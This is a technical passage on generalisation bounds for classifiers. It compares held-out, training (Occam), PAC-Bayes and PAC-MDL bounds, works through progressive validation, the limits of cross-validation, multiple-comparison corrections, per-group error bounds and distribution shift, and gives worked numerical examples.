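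Langford tested the product on decision trees for 13 small public data sets, with $\delta = 0.1$. The held-out bound used a fifth of the data. The training bound was the Occam's razor variant for decision trees. In the table, the training bound uses all the data, and the combined bound uses an 80/20 split.

| Data set | Examples | Held-out bound | Training bound | Combined bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
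| shroom | 8124 | 0.0014 | 0.083 | 0.0014 |
| car | 1728 | 0.141 | 0.303 | 0.155 |
| votes | 435 | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.072 |
| postop | 90 | 0.671 | 0.498 | 0.446 |
| lung | 32 | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.871 |
| yellow | 16 | 0.965 | 0.902 | 0.789 |

Over all 13 data sets, the combined bound was lower than the held-out bound on four, equal on four and higher on five, by at most 0.026. The four improvements were all on data sets with 90 examples or fewer, and on three of those the combined bound was still above 0.78, too high to be useful. Held-out bounds are easy to improve on when the data set is this small. Holding out a fifth of 16 examples gives a test set of three, and two errors on those three give a held-out bound of 0.965.

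### Counting errors on a known batch

Sometimes we already have the inputs that we want to classify, but not their labels. For example, a teacher might know this year's marks but not yet the exam results. In *PAC-MDL Bounds* (MDL stands for "minimum description length"), Blum and Langford (2003) point out that PAC-Bayes bounds, Vapnik–Chervonenkis bounds and several others are all related to the number of bits needed to communicate the labels once the inputs are known, and they turn this into a single bound. Banerjee and Langford state the bound in full in *An Objective Evaluation Criterion for Clustering*.

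Let there be $m$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples from the same source, and let $\sigma$ be a way of labelling all $m+n$ of them that takes $|\sigma|$ bits to describe. Picture the labelled examples as $m$ red balls and the unlabelled ones as $n$ blue balls. If $\sigma$ makes $a$ errors on the red balls and $b$ on the blue ones, chance alone decided how those $a+b$ errors were divided between the colours. Let $\mathrm{Bucket}(m,n,a,b)$ be the probability that at least $b$ of $a+b$ balls drawn without replacement are blue. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\sigma$ at once, the number of errors on the unlabelled examples is at most

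$$\max\{b : \mathrm{Bucket}(m,n,a,b) \geq 2^{-|\sigma|}\,\delta\}.$$

Suppose a classifier thresholds a single feature, and we have 1000 labelled and 1000 unlabelled inputs. Thresholds can label the 2000 inputs in at most 2001 ways, so describing one labelling takes $\log_2 2001 \approx 11$ bits. If the threshold makes no errors on the labelled examples, the bound at $\delta = 0.05$ limits it to 15 errors on the other 1000. If we had fixed the threshold before seeing any labels, the description would take zero bits and the limit would be 4 errors. The zero-bit case is a held-out bound, so the same formula covers a classifier chosen beforehand and one fitted to the labels.

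Choosing among several runs lengthens the description in the same way. Banerjee and Langford clustered documents from three unrelated newsgroups into three clusters and gave each cluster its most common label. The best of ten random starts had a bound of 4.93 per cent, ignoring the choice among the ten. Including the $\log_2 10$ bits needed to identify the chosen run raised the bound to 5.46 per cent.

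### Progressive validation

In *Beating the Hold-Out*, Blum, Kalai and Langford describe progressive validation, in which each held-out example is used first to test the current classifier and then to retrain it before the next test. With 300 held-out examples, this produces 300 classifiers, the last of which has trained on 299 of those examples. On average, the classifiers train on about half of the held-out examples.

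The error count bounds the risk of a randomised classifier that picks one of the 300 for each prediction. We test each classifier on a new example, so its chance of an error on that example is its true risk, regardless of the earlier results. That property is enough for the square-root formula to hold as it would for one classifier tested on 300 examples, even though the errors are not independent. For 6 errors, the formula gives a bound of 0.091.

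Tighter formulas are available. Catoni's argument also works one example at a time, so his bound holds with the KL divergence set to zero, for a value of $C$ fixed in advance. With $C = 1$ the bound is 0.047. Kääriäinen and Langford compute a more careful limit by treating the learning algorithm as an adversary that chooses each round's error probability after seeing the errors so far. They use recursion to work out how misleading the adversary could make the error count. The resulting limit is somewhat looser than the exact binomial limit for a fixed classifier, which is 0.039 here.

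Progressive validation helps most when a few extra examples greatly improve the classifier. Blum and colleagues built such a case with 1000 yes/no features, one of which always equals the label. The learner discards every feature that has been wrong on any example and takes a majority vote among the rest. Each example eliminates about half the useless features, so accuracy stays near 50 per cent for roughly the first ten examples and then quickly rises to 100 per cent. Over 1000 repetitions, holding out ten examples gave a much worse classifier than progressive validation on the same ten.

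### Why a cross-validation average has no such guarantee

Ten-fold cross-validation on 1000 examples tests each of its ten classifiers on 100 examples. If they make 20 errors in all, this does not justify the ceiling of 0.029 that 20 errors in 1000 independent tests of the final classifier would give. The ten classifiers share most of their training data, so their errors are not independent. The final classifier is also none of the ten, because it is trained on all 1000 examples, and Kääriäinen and Langford note that its error need not, in general, be close to theirs.

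Blum and colleagues prove a more modest result about the randomised classifier that picks one of the ten for each prediction. The cross-validation average estimates that classifier's risk at least as accurately as a single fold does, and the square-root bound holds as if there were 100 test examples, which gives an upper bound of 0.142.

Averaging over many folds can give an estimate as bad as one from a single test. Blum and colleagues use an example from Kearns and Ron, in which a learner predicts "positive" for everything if it has seen an even number of positive examples and "negative" otherwise. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so the true risk is one half, and each fold holds out one example. If the full sample has an odd number of positives, removing a positive example leaves an even number, so the learner correctly predicts "positive", and removing a negative one leaves an odd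 number, so it correctly predicts "negative". The average error over 1000 folds is then zero. If the full sample has an even number of positives, every prediction is wrong and the average error is 100 per cent.

### Choosing among many classifiers on one held-out set

Suppose we train 10,000 candidate classifiers and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on the 300 held-out examples, and it again makes 6. The upper bound of 0.039 is no longer valid. If all 10,000 had a true risk of 0.07 and erred independently, at least one would make 6 or fewer errors with probability 0.56.

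Dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates on the list corrects for this, as in the Occam's razor bound with equal weights. The failure probability allowed for each candidate drops from 0.05 to 0.000005, and the upper bound on the error rises to 0.082. This probably overcorrects, because real candidates make many of the same errors.

The PAC-Bayes bound needs no correction for the number of candidates if they are all weight vectors on the same features. Even so, the corrected held-out bound of 0.082 is only a third of the PAC-Bayes bound of 0.246, and it would take about $10^{26}$ candidates to raise it to 0.246. If each candidate used a different kernel, and so had its own prior, dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates in the PAC-Bayes bound too would raise the Gibbs bound from 0.123 to 0.135.

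This calculation assumes that we wrote down the list before looking at the held-out results. In practice people look at the error count, adjust something and train again. There are 301 possible counts each time, and each could have led to a different next candidate. Over twelve rounds, about $10^{27}$ candidates could have come up, and a union bound over all of them gives an upper bound of 0.25 on the error. The PAC-Bayes bound is now slightly better, because the twelve rounds did not affect the prior.

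We can limit what we find out after each round to whether the new candidate beat the best so far. Then at most 4095 candidates could have come up in twelve rounds, and the upper bound is 0.078.

### When the PAC-Bayes bound is worth reporting

If the classifier was trained on every labelled example, leaving no held-out data, the PAC-Bayes bound still gives a valid upper bound on the true risk without new labels. For $w$, however, eleven fresh examples classified without error give a held-out bound of 0.238, which is lower than the PAC-Bayes bound of 0.246 computed from 1000 training examples. A classifier with a true risk of 0.02 gets all eleven right 80 per cent of the time. The PAC-Bayes bound is therefore a strong choice only if fresh labels are impractical to obtain, for example because each one takes years of medical follow-up.

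The evidence is mixed on which bounds are tighter when labels are few. Langford found training bounds generally better than held-out bounds below 100 examples, but some of the held-out sets had as few as three. In experiments by Foong and colleagues and by Lamb and colleagues, held-out bounds were usually tighter once the held-out share was large enough. In the simulations of *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026), the true risk stayed near 0.22 and PAC-Bayes bounds were wider than those from the simpler formulas, especially with cross-validated data.

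Someone who wants an upper bound on the error of one classifier, and can spare a few dozen labelled examples, should hold them out and report the exact binomial bound. The PAC-Bayes bound is the better choice when the training procedure needs every label, or when so many people have tuned against the held-out set that nobody knows how often it was used. Adding the PAC-Bayes bound with a small share of $\delta$ loosens the binomial bound only slightly, but people will rarely quote the PAC-Bayes bound.

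### Errors concentrated in one group

Both ceilings limit the average error over the whole source. A classifier with a true risk of 2 per cent could have an error rate of 20 per cent on a group that forms a tenth of the data, if it makes no errors on anyone else. With the ceiling of 0.039, the group's error rate could be up to 39 per cent. The group can also be one of the two classes. If 2 per cent of students fail the exam, a classifier that always predicts a pass has a true risk of 0.02 and identifies none of the students who need help.

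An upper bound on the group's error requires examples from the group. If the group has 30 of the 300 held-out examples and 3 of the 6 errors, its held-out bound is 0.239. A PAC-Bayes bound loosens more with the smaller sample, because the KL divergence stays the same. For a group with 100 of the 1000 training examples and the same mix of margins, the 32 nats of KL divergence are divided by 100 instead of 1000, and the bound on the Gibbs risk rises from 0.123 to 0.42. The fairness bounds of Bastian and colleagues have each group's sample size in the denominator and use $\delta/4$ for each limit.

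With twenty groups, we have to divide $\delta$ by twenty. Without this correction, singling out the worst-looking group afterwards is the same mistake as testing 10,000 classifiers and reporting the best one.

### Data that change after the test

Suppose no input is more than $c$ times as frequent in deployment as in the source, and the distribution of labels for each input is unchanged. Then each possible error is at most $c$ times as probable, so the true risk is at most $c$ times what it was. With $c = 3$, the upper bound of 0.039 becomes 0.117. Inputs that never occurred in the source need a separate allowance. If they make up 5 per cent of the new data, they can raise the risk by up to 0.05, since the classifier might get all of them wrong.

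For the Gibbs classifier, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, avoid multiplying the whole risk by $c$. The Gibbs risk equals half the probability $d$ that two independent draws from the posterior disagree, plus the probability $e$ that both err. Measuring disagreement takes no labels, so we can measure it directly on the new inputs. In the case where $c$ is the largest ratio of frequencies, their theorem reads

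$$R_T(Q) \leq \tfrac12 d_T(Q) + c\, e_S(Q) + \eta,$$

where $S$ is the old source, $T$ the new one, and $\eta$ the allowance for inputs that the old source never produced. In the running example at $\mu = 8$, the training sample gives $\frac12 d = 0.024$ and $e = 0.016$. If the draws disagree no more often on the new inputs than on the old ones, then with $c = 3$ the right-hand side is about 0.072, compared with 0.120 from tripling the whole Gibbs risk. (These are sample values. A guarantee would need upper limits on $d_T$ and $e_S$.)

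We cannot find $c$ from unlabelled data if the labelling rule may have changed, because $c$ compares the frequencies of input–label pairs. The earlier bound in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2018) has the same problem. It bounds the new risk using the old risk, the change in disagreement between draws, and a further term that nobody can estimate without labels from the new source. Some such term is unavoidable. Suppose the inputs stay the same and every label flips. The Gibbs classifier's old risk is 0.04 and the draws disagree as often as before, but its new risk is 0.96, so the remaining term must be at least 0.92.

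After a change, people often have to decide whether to adapt the classifier or keep the existing one. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) applies a PAC-Bayes bound to the difference in risk between the adapted and existing classifiers. The existing classifier is part of the loss function, so it adds no second KL divergence, provided we chose it using a separate pilot sample. If we choose it using the same sample as the bound, this argument fails, much as a held-out bound is not valid after we use the held-out sample to choose among 10,000 candidates.

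### Many certificates

An organisation that certifies 200 classifiers at $\delta = 0.05$ may issue up to ten false certificates on average, without knowing which. For 20 classifiers, each tested on its own held-out set, the probability that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 0.64. For all 20 bounds to hold together with probability at least 0.95, we use $\delta/20$ for each, which raises the bound for 6 errors in 300 held-out examples from 0.039 to 0.055. PAC-Bayes bounds are so loose that they will fail with probability much smaller than $\delta$, but the exact held-out bound can fail with probability close to $\delta$.

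Publishing only the good results makes a published bound much more likely to be false. Suppose 1000 classifiers all have a true risk of 0.05, and each is tested on its own sample of 300 examples. About 7 of them will make 6 errors or fewer and get an upper bound below 0.04. If only those bounds are published, all of them are false.
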